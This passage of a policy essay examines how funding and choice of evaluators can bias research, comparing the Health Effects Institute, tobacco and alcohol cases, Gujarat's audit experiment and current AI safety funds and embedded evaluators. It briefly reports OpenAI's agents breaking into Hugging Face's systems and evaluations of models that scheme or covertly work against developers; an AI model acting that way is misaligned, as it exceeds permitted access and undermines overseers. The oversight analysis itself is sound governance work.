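HEI's method is slow. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the US government's audit office, counted 49 projects under way and four complete, six years after HEI opened. The Six Cities reanalysis took about three years. That pace is acceptable for air pollution, which changes slowly, but an AI company may replace a model several times in three years.

HEI depends on funding from the government as well as from industry. According to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), the agency granted HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020. The EPA's grants for HEI's main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025. Industry's contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, so industry's share of the combined amount rose from 55 to 70 percent. The EPA's total support for HEI increased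 over the same period, because the agency more than doubled its payments for HEI's separate energy research. Still, HEI's reputation rests on balanced funding, and the funding for its main programme became less balanced.

In July 2025, the EPA announced that it would close its research office, which had managed the partnership with HEI (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). The announcement came too late to explain the fall in grants, but it shows that public money can be as unreliable as a company's donation.

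### Firewalls that failed

The Council for Tobacco Research looked a lot like HEI from the outside. American cigarette makers founded it under another name in 1954, soon after research linked smoking to lung cancer, and promised the public impartial science. An advisory board of respected outside scientists reviewed grant applications, and the council eventually gave more than $280 million to over 1,000 researchers. It closed after the industry's legal settlement with American states in 1998.

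The council broke the rule on appointments because the companies controlled the organisation that chose its board. The companies' lawyers could also bypass the board by funding "special projects". In 1995 Lisa Bero and colleagues studied internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson and found that lawyers had selected research for its value in court and in public debate. Researchers' right to publish was also weak. Freddy Homburger, who had found cancer in hamsters that breathed cigarette smoke, later testified that the council had pressed him not to use the word "cancer" in his paper.

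Even the grants the board chose on merit helped the companies. Many went to sound research on the basic biology of disease, and few addressed whether cigarettes caused it. A 1989 survey of the council's grantees found that the great majority believed smoking caused lung cancer, so the money had evidently not changed their minds. But the companies could still point to a large research programme as a sign that the question was open. They benefited from which research was funded, without swaying the researchers, so disclosure or honest peer review would have done little to stop it.

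The industry kept even less distance from the research when it wanted a particular answer. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study of Secondhand Tobacco Smoke* describes how scientists at R.J. Reynolds designed a study to oppose a proposed American rule on smoking at work. Company staff did the fieldwork and laboratory analysis, and the published paper did not reveal the company's full role. It concluded that people breathed far more smoke at home than at work. Independent researchers later found in the data that most of the "smoking workplaces" restricted smoking and that people smoked few cigarettes there. As with Six Cities, outsiders needed the underlying data to judge the result, but this time their analysis did not support it.

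#### The alcohol trial

In the American alcohol trial, officials broke the firewall before the research began. The NIH planned to assign about 7,800 people to one drink a day or none and follow them for around six years. Five large alcohol companies agreed to provide $67.7 million of the roughly $100 million cost. They paid through a foundation that supports the NIH, which was meant to keep them away from the science.

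The *New York Times* reported in March 2018 that officials at the NIH's alcohol institute, along with scientists, had courted the companies for donations in 2013 and 2014, although NIH policy does not allow staff to solicit them. An internal review found that officials had hidden some of these contacts from colleagues, and that the scientist who went on to lead the trial had an unfair advantage in the competition for that role. The discussions also appeared designed to persuade the companies that the trial would show a benefit. The trial was too small and short to reveal much about cancer, so it could have found that a daily drink helped the heart while missing a serious harm.

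The NIH stopped the trial in June 2018. The foundation could not protect the trial's independence because the firewall started with the donation, after the people seeking the money had discussed the research with the donors. A better rule would have required the research question and the method of choosing researchers to be settled before anyone approached a company, and would have applied to officials as well as donors.

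#### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017 and pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years. Its first president, Derek Yach, had helped create the World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control. The foundation had its own board and claimed full independence, but the WHO refused to work with it and urged governments to do the same.

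The main thing missing was a rule that made the funding commitment binding. Philip Morris was the only significant funder, and in 2020 it and the foundation agreed to cut the later payments to less than half the original amount. A foundation that expects to renegotiate with its only donor has a reason not to upset that donor, even if the contract forbids the donor from interfering with its research. The pledge ended early, with a final payment in 2023, and the foundation later changed its name and gave up tobacco industry money.

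The foundation's mission was also a problem, because it promoted a switch from cigarettes to less harmful nicotine products, which Philip Morris was selling. The switch may well save lives, and supporting it is not a sign of corruption. But by choosing the mission, the company also chose the research question, so an independent board could only select among researchers working on a programme that already suited the company. HEI's purpose is less favourable to its sponsors, since a study of exhaust fumes can easily lead to stricter limits on cars.

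### Compulsory levies

A levy prevents donors from withdrawing their funding. Since the mid-2000s, Italy has made drug companies pay 5 percent of what they spend on promoting medicines to doctors, with some spending exempt. The national medicines agency uses part of the money to fund independent research. In the first three rounds, from 2005 to 2007, it funded about 150 of roughly 1,200 proposals.

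A levy can pay for research that companies neglect. Patients normally take trastuzumab, an expensive breast cancer drug, for a year, and its manufacturer had little reason to find out whether nine weeks would be enough. The Short-HER trial, which Italian researchers ran with the agency's support, tested this in about 1,250 women and gave doctors two findings they needed. It couldn't show that nine weeks worked as well against the cancer, which favoured the existing treatment, but the shorter treatment caused heart problems in 4 percent of patients instead of 13 percent.

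The Italian scheme has produced useful studies, though there is little evidence on whether it has made drug research as a whole less biased. Although the law required companies to pay, it did not ensure that the government spent the money promptly. The agency's calls for proposals became irregular, which made it hard for research groups to plan.

For years, gambling companies in Britain had to contribute to research, education and treatment but could decide how much, and some gave as little as £1. Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity whose critics doubted that it could be independent of the industry. Since April 2025, a levy has required the companies to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of the money they keep after paying out winnings, which the government expected to raise about £100 million a year. A fifth goes to research, mostly through Britain's public research funder, UK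 Research and Innovation, and gambling companies have no say in which projects get the money.

The research is too recent to show whether the British levy has reduced bias. The levy has fixed token donations, and no operator can punish researchers by paying less. The fund still grows and shrinks with the industry's revenue. This creates a weaker conflict of interest than a direct grant does, because no single study is likely to change the total much, but a government that relies on the revenue may become less keen to restrict the industry.

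An AI levy could work the same way, and it would also collect money from companies that now give nothing. It would need a law and a definition of which developers pay. A body outside the ministry that promotes the AI industry would need to distribute the money.

### What a working firewall needs

These cases suggest five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What happened without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
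| Binding money | No payer can cut or cancel its contribution because of a result | Philip Morris renegotiated its pledge |
| Independent appointments | Payers do not choose the people who select research, and the rule applies before fundraising starts | Tobacco lawyers bypassed the advisory board, and NIH officials courted donors |
| A long fixed term | Funding lasts for several years and comes up for renewal on a set date | Italy's irregular calls made planning difficult |
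| Publication rights | All results become public, and payers cannot delay or edit them | The tobacco council pressed a grantee over his wording |
| Separate review | People who did not choose or conduct a study check its methods and conclusions | R.J. Reynolds presented its study without revealing how far it had controlled the work |

The evidence for these rules is thin. HEI is one success, and the failures are well known because journalists and courts exposed them. Other funds may have broken some of the rules without doing harm. Independent appointments probably matter most, since people a company controls can find ways around the other rules.

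Another advantage of HEI is that its two main funders wanted different answers, so each had a reason to watch the other. Rules cannot easily reproduce this check, and companies that share an interest don't provide it, however many of them contribute. When American cigarette makers pooled their money, for example, they funded a joint defence of cigarettes.

### The AI funds

Two industry-backed funds for AI safety research resemble HEI in some respects. The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Alignment Project funds research on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, and belongs to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

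| Condition | Health Effects Institute | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding money | Partly: the law gives car makers a reason to pay | No: voluntary contributions | Partly: public money and voluntary contributions |
| Independent appointments | Yes | No, since 2025 | Partly: an independent panel, but funders may also score applications |
| Long fixed term | Yes: five-year plans | No: the fund is spending what remains | No: one round so far |
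| Publication rights | Yes: all results | No guarantee announced | Case by case |
| Separate review of results | Yes | None announced | No: the project's own team reviews final reports |

#### The AI Safety Fund

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund has raised more than $10 million since October 2023 from the Forum's four founding companies and from philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. HEI receives more than that in one year. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

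An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund and awarded its grants, which provided a reasonable firewall. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, the companies' own association, took over. The Forum now manages a fund whose purposes include independent testing of its members' models. Nobody seems to have planned this, but it removed the most important safeguard. The Forum could restore that safeguard by hiring another outside administrator.

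In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions "a rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers. One grant went to Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deception, to build tools for spotting AI agents that scheme against their users. Another went to SecureBio to test whether AI agents could help cause large-scale harm. The Forum's member companies have an interest in both projects because they need to know whether their models are dangerous. They also have an interest in how alarming the published results are, and the Forum now controls the grants.

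The process took about a year from the call for proposals to the announcement. That is quick by HEI's standards but slow for tests of particular AI models.

#### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is larger and has better rules. It started in July 2025 with £15 million, and new partners brought the total to £27 million in February 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Its backers include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, charities, venture capital investors, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The February announcements did not say how much Anthropic or Microsoft gave.

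A government institute runs the process and separates some of the roles that HEI separates. Its staff help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, but a staff member who helps an applicant can't sit on the panel that assesses the application. A selection board then makes the final decision.

The weak point is that the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria". HEI's sponsors can't do this. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, used the rule harmlessly to reserve up to $1 million for Canadian research. But the rule would also let an AI company favour proposals that suited its products, though there is no sign that one did.

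OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant does not influence how the project selects research. This is plausible, because OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed the proposals, and its money allowed more of them to go ahead. Anthropic joined before applications opened, so the timing gives no such assurance in its case. The institute could settle the matter by publishing which funders scored applications and barring AI companies from scoring them in future.

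The advisers who guide the project's direction and research focus include Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and a scientist at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio is also an adviser, and one of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. The institute considers conflicts of interest when it assesses applications, and Bengio may have had no part in the decision. Publishing the recusals for each application would let outsiders check whether he did.

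Publication is less secure under the Alignment Project than at HEI. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that any restrictions will depend on the project and its funding source, and that applicants should check the requirements with their funder before releasing results. Some caution is sensible, since a paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards could help criminals, and projects with venture capital may involve trade secrets. But a general instruction to check with the funder gives a company more opportunity to delay a paper than a narrow rule on dangerous information would. HEI avoids this problem by promising in advance to publish everything.

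The project also has no secure future. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round for that summer. By August the AI Security Institute's web page *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The fund's £27 million is more than twice HEI's annual income, so its main financial weakness is the lack of a regular schedule. Researchers who hope for another grant can't tell who will control the next one, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with all the current backers.

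### How far the model suits AI

A pooled fund works best on questions that both sides agree evidence can settle. Krewski's team could count deaths and compare them with pollution, and the EPA and the car makers broadly agreed on what a fair check would look like. Researchers can similarly test whether an AI model deceives its users or helps with a cyberattack, but they can't test the chance that AI will cause human extinction this way. A fund can keep companies from choosing the forecasters, but its committee will still have to decide whose judgement to trust, and it will need some basis for that choice besides independence from industry.

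The choice of research questions may be a bigger problem for AI than the choice of grant recipients. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems safer, on the assumption that developers will keep building more capable ones. A company can sincerely support that work and still prefer not to pay for research on whether it should stop. The Alignment Project accepts proposals on governance, but only if they fit its priorities. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because better alignment could prevent the harm, whereas much of the council's research avoided the question of harm. Even so, a fund that supports only technical fixes will produce more experts on them, and legislators may hear less from people who study whether to pause or ban development. A committee with no industry members could correct this by reserving some money for questions that no sponsor proposed.

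Governments also don't oppose the AI industry as reliably as the EPA opposed the car makers. Britain wants AI investment, and its institute relies on the companies' cooperation to test their newest models. Public money in the Alignment Project therefore provides less of a counterweight than the EPA did at HEI. Private philanthropy could provide some of the missing counterweight, though the largest philanthropic funders have their own ties to the companies.

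HEI's practice of reanalysing disputed findings may be a more useful model for AI than its grants. For example, METR's published assessment of Anthropic lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. A pooled fund could pay a second team to examine that evidence in confidence and publish its verdict on METR's conclusions, as Krewski's team did for the Six Cities study. Fees for regular audits of particular companies raise separate problems, but an occasional check of a disputed finding would fit HEI's model. Such a check would work only if Anthropic agreed to open its records, as Harvard did, or if a law required it to.

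## The case for neutral assignment and payment of assessors

A pooled fund can pay for research on AI risk in general, but someone also has to check what each company is doing, and companies currently choose who does that. Bak-Coleman's worry that evaluators will go easy on a company to get invited back applies even if the company never asks for leniency. If it stops inviting assessors whose reports it dislikes, lenient assessors will get most of the work, including those who are sincerely easy to satisfy. Supporters of neutral assignment want a body other than the company to pick the assessor and pay the fee, so that assessors don't lose work or pay for writing harsh reports.

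### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Under the usual "issuer-pays" arrangement, the company that sells a bond pays an agency to rate it, and can go to another agency if it expects a better rating there. Before 2008 the agencies gave their top ratings to many securities built from risky American mortgages. Investors who had relied on the ratings lost heavily when borrowers stopped paying, and the losses helped cause the financial crisis.

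The agencies also had poor models and too much faith in house prices, so the failure alone doesn't prove that the fees biased them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that come closer to showing bias. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency and found that the internal surveillance team judged bundles of debt more accurately than the business-minded team that issued the ratings. The gap between the teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

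Reforms mostly left issuers free to choose their rating agency. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge upfront, which made it harder for an issuer to withhold a fee over a disappointing rating but didn't stop it from hiring another agency next time. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new securities, but the final law told regulators to study the idea instead. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

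### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested such a reform in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons to measure air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

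Nobody trusted the audit reports, although the system's rules looked strict. Audit teams needed fresh certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000, and auditors and plants both said that 10,000 to 15,000 could buy a report. At those prices, some auditors were almost certainly skipping measurements.

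The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 to hire their own auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin.
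- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

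Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because they were less likely to attract attention there than very low readings would be. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

The plants also polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these plants had the most to lose once it started receiving honest reports.

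Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more truthfully at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the false reports can't all have come from a few dishonest firms that the experiment excluded. Much of the problem lay in how plants hired and paid their auditors.

#### Which part did the work

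The researchers introduced most of the parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in its own right, but it comes from comparing the two years, not from randomization.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee alone would do little, since a plant could still pay the auditor on the side. With rechecks alone, auditors who wanted plants to hire them again would still gain from a reputation for leniency. With assignment alone, an auditor whose fee was too low might still skip the measurements. This reasoning about the design is sensible, but it isn't a result. A government that copied only the random assignment couldn't count on an 80 percent fall in false reports.

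The experiment also left two practical problems unresolved. It did not show whether industry would willingly pay for auditors it could not choose, because the researchers had raised the money for the central pool. Better auditors also can't help when companies don't submit audits, and each year roughly three in ten plants in both groups submitted none, though the law allowed the regulator to close them for it.

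### Who chooses AI's evaluators

In most arrangements for frontier AI in late 2026, the company picks its own evaluator, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' association, defended this discretion, saying that developers may engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. A developer does know a lot about when a test would be informative, but it could also use this discretion to avoid tests that would embarrass it.

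#### The September pledges and the Accord

In September 2026 the public learned more about how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

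Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the technical case for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Outsiders had usually tested a model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors and controls its models. The argument is convincing, but an evaluator who works inside the company needs its cooperation every day, which makes it more important to settle who controls the arrangement.

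At the end of September, the leading American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards the auditors will presumably apply.

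The deadline will get more companies to use auditors, which has some value, but a company that hires its own auditor can also replace it. Gujarat's old system had that flaw even though a court had made the audits compulsory. Several governments may soon have to decide who hires the auditors, since News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

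#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic wrote the criteria it used to choose METR as its first embedded evaluator. The two had worked together before. In May 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated version that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September.

No law obliges Anthropic to keep METR inside, so Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, as could METR.

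METR refuses company money, so it has no fee to lose and avoids the issuer-pays problem in its literal form. But it can still lose access, which an evaluator needs to be useful to the public and attractive to donors. A central funding pool would therefore change less for METR than it did for Gujarat's auditors, while a rule that stopped companies from choosing or dismissing their evaluators would change more.

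METR has also assessed models with no company involvement, including models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anyone can download those models, so the developers could neither choose METR nor dismiss it. This approach works only for tests on a released model and can't reveal what happened during training.

#### OpenAI's four agreements

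OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some findings |
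| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward | METR takes no payment for risk assessments and sets its own priorities within the agreed limits |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls all four good choices and credits OpenAI for acting when nobody forced it to. But Mowshowitz also thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge and that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That seems fair. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a group whose main job is to help the company's researchers isn't checking the company on the public's behalf.

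Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the power an assessed company holds over its assessors. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of management but is still part of the organisation under assessment.

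Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, subject to redactions, and will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. This improves on some earlier work. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

Transluce's published terms don't say who can end the pilot early. OpenAI could deal with an unwelcome evaluator without ending the pilot early, because it lasts six weeks and the two sides haven't settled the details of a larger assessment planned for early 2027. Transluce will write its report on OpenAI while negotiating access for that assessment.

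A company can also narrow an assessment while it is under way. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen added that the company was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" during the talks. Nightingale, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, judged the access too narrow to assess the claims Apollo had agreed to examine.

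Outsiders can't tell which side has described the original understanding correctly. Apollo's public complaint is evidence against the simplest worry, that evaluators stay quiet to protect their access. But Apollo could get a wider assignment only by persuading OpenAI or embarrassing it. In Gujarat, by contrast, the audit rules specified which pollutants to measure, and a plant couldn't restrict its auditor to one chimney.

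#### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Altman's pledge. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR and Transluce, who have a direct interest in the terms. The letter sets five conditions:

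- Evaluators should be independent. A frontier company should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on what they find.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different views and expertise.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that they can expect to survive such findings.
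- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff.

OpenAI's agreements meet some of these conditions. The company chose several organisations, and Transluce can take concerns directly to a board committee. The agreement with Transluce does not meet the last condition, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Under the letter's five conditions, the company still chooses the evaluator. It could follow all five during an assessment and then invite a different evaluator the next year. The condition on retaliation comes closest to addressing this, but failing to renew an invitation rarely looks like retaliation, and the company can always say that it wanted different expertise. Funding that continued after a harsh report would keep the evaluator in business but wouldn't get it invited back.

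### The clearinghouse proposal

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that Congress take the choice of auditor away from AI companies. A federal clearinghouse would oversee private auditing firms, accredit those that meet minimum standards, and assign them to audits. Companies that opt in would pay fees to support the accredited auditors, including new firms that might otherwise struggle to get started.

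The proposal has much in common with the Gujarat experiment, but some important parts differ.

| Part | Gujarat experiment | Clearinghouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to take part | A court order covered all plants of certain kinds | Companies opt in to the fees |
| Qualified auditors | Firms that the state had already certified | Firms that pass a new accreditation process |
| Assignment | Random | Neutral, though not necessarily random |
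| Payment | Fixed fee from a pool of research money | Industry fees |
| Rechecks | A random 20 percent of readings | Not among the four main recommendations |
| Pay for accuracy | Yes, in the second year | Not among the four main recommendations |

The opt-in fees are the weakest part of the plan. A company that expects a bad report can decline to join, and one that has received a bad report may be able to stop paying. The clearinghouse would then have a reason to please companies in general, even though its evaluators would no longer have a reason to please a particular company. A compulsory levy would avoid this, as would a rule that companies can't release or train certain models without an assigned audit. Either would need stronger support in Congress than a voluntary scheme, which may be why the memo proposes opting in.

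The lack of rechecks also matters because assignment removes one reason to be lenient, but an assigned evaluator can still be careless or hope for a job at the company. Gujarat's auditors knew that someone might repeat their measurements within days. The clearinghouse could similarly send a second accredited team to repeat a sample of tests, and the fees would have to cover the extra cost.

#### Too few evaluators

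Random assignment was easy in Gujarat because 42 audit firms worked in the sample in the first year, and more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use. Far fewer organisations can study a frontier model from the inside, and they specialise in different risks. It would make little sense to choose at random between Apollo and a group that studies biological weapons to test whether a model schemes against its developers.

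The clearinghouse would have to match evaluators to questions and draw lots only when several were qualified. Even if there were only one candidate, neutral assignment would keep the company from dismissing that evaluator or refusing to work with it again.

More money should attract more evaluators, as the better fee in Gujarat seems to have done. Accreditation could reduce their number if established groups write standards that suit themselves. An article on the website The State of AI lists three further objections: there is no agreed method to certify AI evaluators against, there is no body to accredit them, and standards take years to write while companies release models within weeks. The article replies that the criteria now used to audit companies' data security didn't exist either until somebody wrote them. That answers the first two objections better than the third. The clearinghouse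 could keep up more easily if it accredited evaluators for competence and independence and let them choose the tests.

Companies also have a legitimate reason to want some say in who assesses them. An embedded evaluator may see secrets that criminals or foreign governments would like to steal, and METR disclosed two notable security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. A company should be able to object to a particular person or organisation on security grounds, but it should have to explain the objection to the clearinghouse, which would then pick the replacement.

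#### Political control

A neutral body must favour neither the government nor the industry. Garcia and Siegel Singh recognise that this has become harder in the United States, and they cite two Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. They expect more partisan influence on agencies as a result, so they want private firms to do the technical work under federal oversight.

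This protects the audits only in part, because the clearinghouse would also be a federal body. An administration could accredit weak auditors to help a friendly company, or send the harshest ones to punish a critic. Random assignment offers some protection that the memo's looser "neutral" assignment does not, since officials can't steer a public draw, but accreditation would remain open to abuse. A board appointed jointly by the government and the companies, like that of the Health Effects Institute, would be harder for either to capture, although the two sometimes want the same things from AI.

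#### Judgements that are hard to recheck

A pollution reading is a number that a second team with the same equipment can measure again ten days later. Some AI assessments can also be repeated. For example, a second team can rerun a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack if the team has the same model version and settings. But even numerical results can depend on the evaluator's choices. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how METR processed the results.

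Other assessments are judgements about an argument. METR's May review, for example, examined Anthropic's case about the risk of catastrophe from a model that automates AI research. A second team could read the same evidence and disagree, and taking another sample wouldn't settle the matter. The accuracy bonus would be hard to copy for such work. If the clearinghouse paid evaluators more when a second team agreed with them, evaluators would have a reason to guess what others think and to avoid unusual conclusions, even correct ones.

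Close contact may also bias judgement in ways that assignment can't prevent. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and others, who argued that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Gujarat's auditors reported much more honestly once their incentives changed, which suggests the argument is too pessimistic for simple measurements by people who visit a plant three times a year. But Apollo's team will spend four months among OpenAI's researchers and judge work those researchers care about. The clearinghouse could limit how long a team stays with one company, as Gujarat did, and have evaluators who never worked on site review the conclusions.

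## The case for many funders

A single clearinghouse that assigns evaluators, or a single committee that runs a pooled fund, has power over who gets work. People who favor having many funders doubt that any such body can be neutral, because governments, companies and philanthropists all want something from AI. They would rather have experts depend on a range of funders whose interests differ.

Having many funders can help in two ways. It limits sway, because an organisation with several donors can survive the loss of one and so has less reason to soften a report that one of them will dislike. It also limits selection, because a field with several funders can support experts whom one funder would turn down. An organisation can have the first protection while its field lacks the second. For example, if twenty organisations each had ten donors, and all the donors liked the same kind of expert,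 the field would still be lopsided.

### How selection can bias a field

The main argument for having many funders is that money can bias a field even if every researcher is honest and no funder interferes. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed how in a 2017 computer model of what they called industrial selection. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) describes and extends the model.

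In Holman and Bruner's model, 20 scientists try to find out which of two treatments works better. Each scientist tests whichever treatment looks better so far, then updates that belief using their own and their colleagues' results. Their methods differ, and some favour the worse treatment. The company that sells the worse treatment funds scientists whose methods favour it by more than a set margin, and the money lets them produce more results. The community moves away from the better treatment, even though nobody cheats or switches methods. The effect grows as methods become more varied, because the company has more extreme ones to choose from. This is a problem for philosophers who recommend diverse approaches as a protection against bias.

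Holman and Bruner's real example is anti-arrhythmic heart drugs, whose makers funded scientists whose methods favoured the drugs. These scientists had concluded on their own that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives, because irregular heartbeats often lead to heart attacks. Others doubted it. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), studies that measured irregular heartbeats found the drugs highly successful. Later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs substantially increased them, but thousands of patients had died by then.

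An independent funder doesn't necessarily correct the bias. When Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model that rewarded the most productive scientists, the bias got worse, because the company's money had made the scientists it funded more productive. The agency did better if it ignored company-funded work when judging applicants. But as Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out, the agency would need to know which work the company had funded, and researchers often fail to disclose their funding.

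Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also thought the original model made selection too easy, because the company knew in advance how each scientist's method would turn out. In their version, the company has to learn by trial and error which of 100 scientists produce results it likes. The company still prevented agreement on the truth in many runs. When they added a second funder that chose scientists at random, the community usually reached the right answer, though more slowly than with random funding alone.

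These are simulations, so they show that selection could bias a field, but not how often it does. Regulation may also limit selection. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that drug approval rules leave companies fewer methods to choose from. No regulator prescribes a method for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a funder in that field has many to choose from.

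### A worked example

Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Two say 2 percent, two say 6, two say 10, two say 14 and two say 18. Each publishes one paper a year, so the average published estimate is 10 percent. All ten are honest, and none will change their mind.

A funder that worries about AI now backs the four researchers with the highest estimates, and its grants let each of them publish six papers a year. The field produces 30 papers instead of ten, and the average estimate is

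(12 × 18 + 12 × 14 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 6 + 2 × 2) ÷ 30 = 14 percent.

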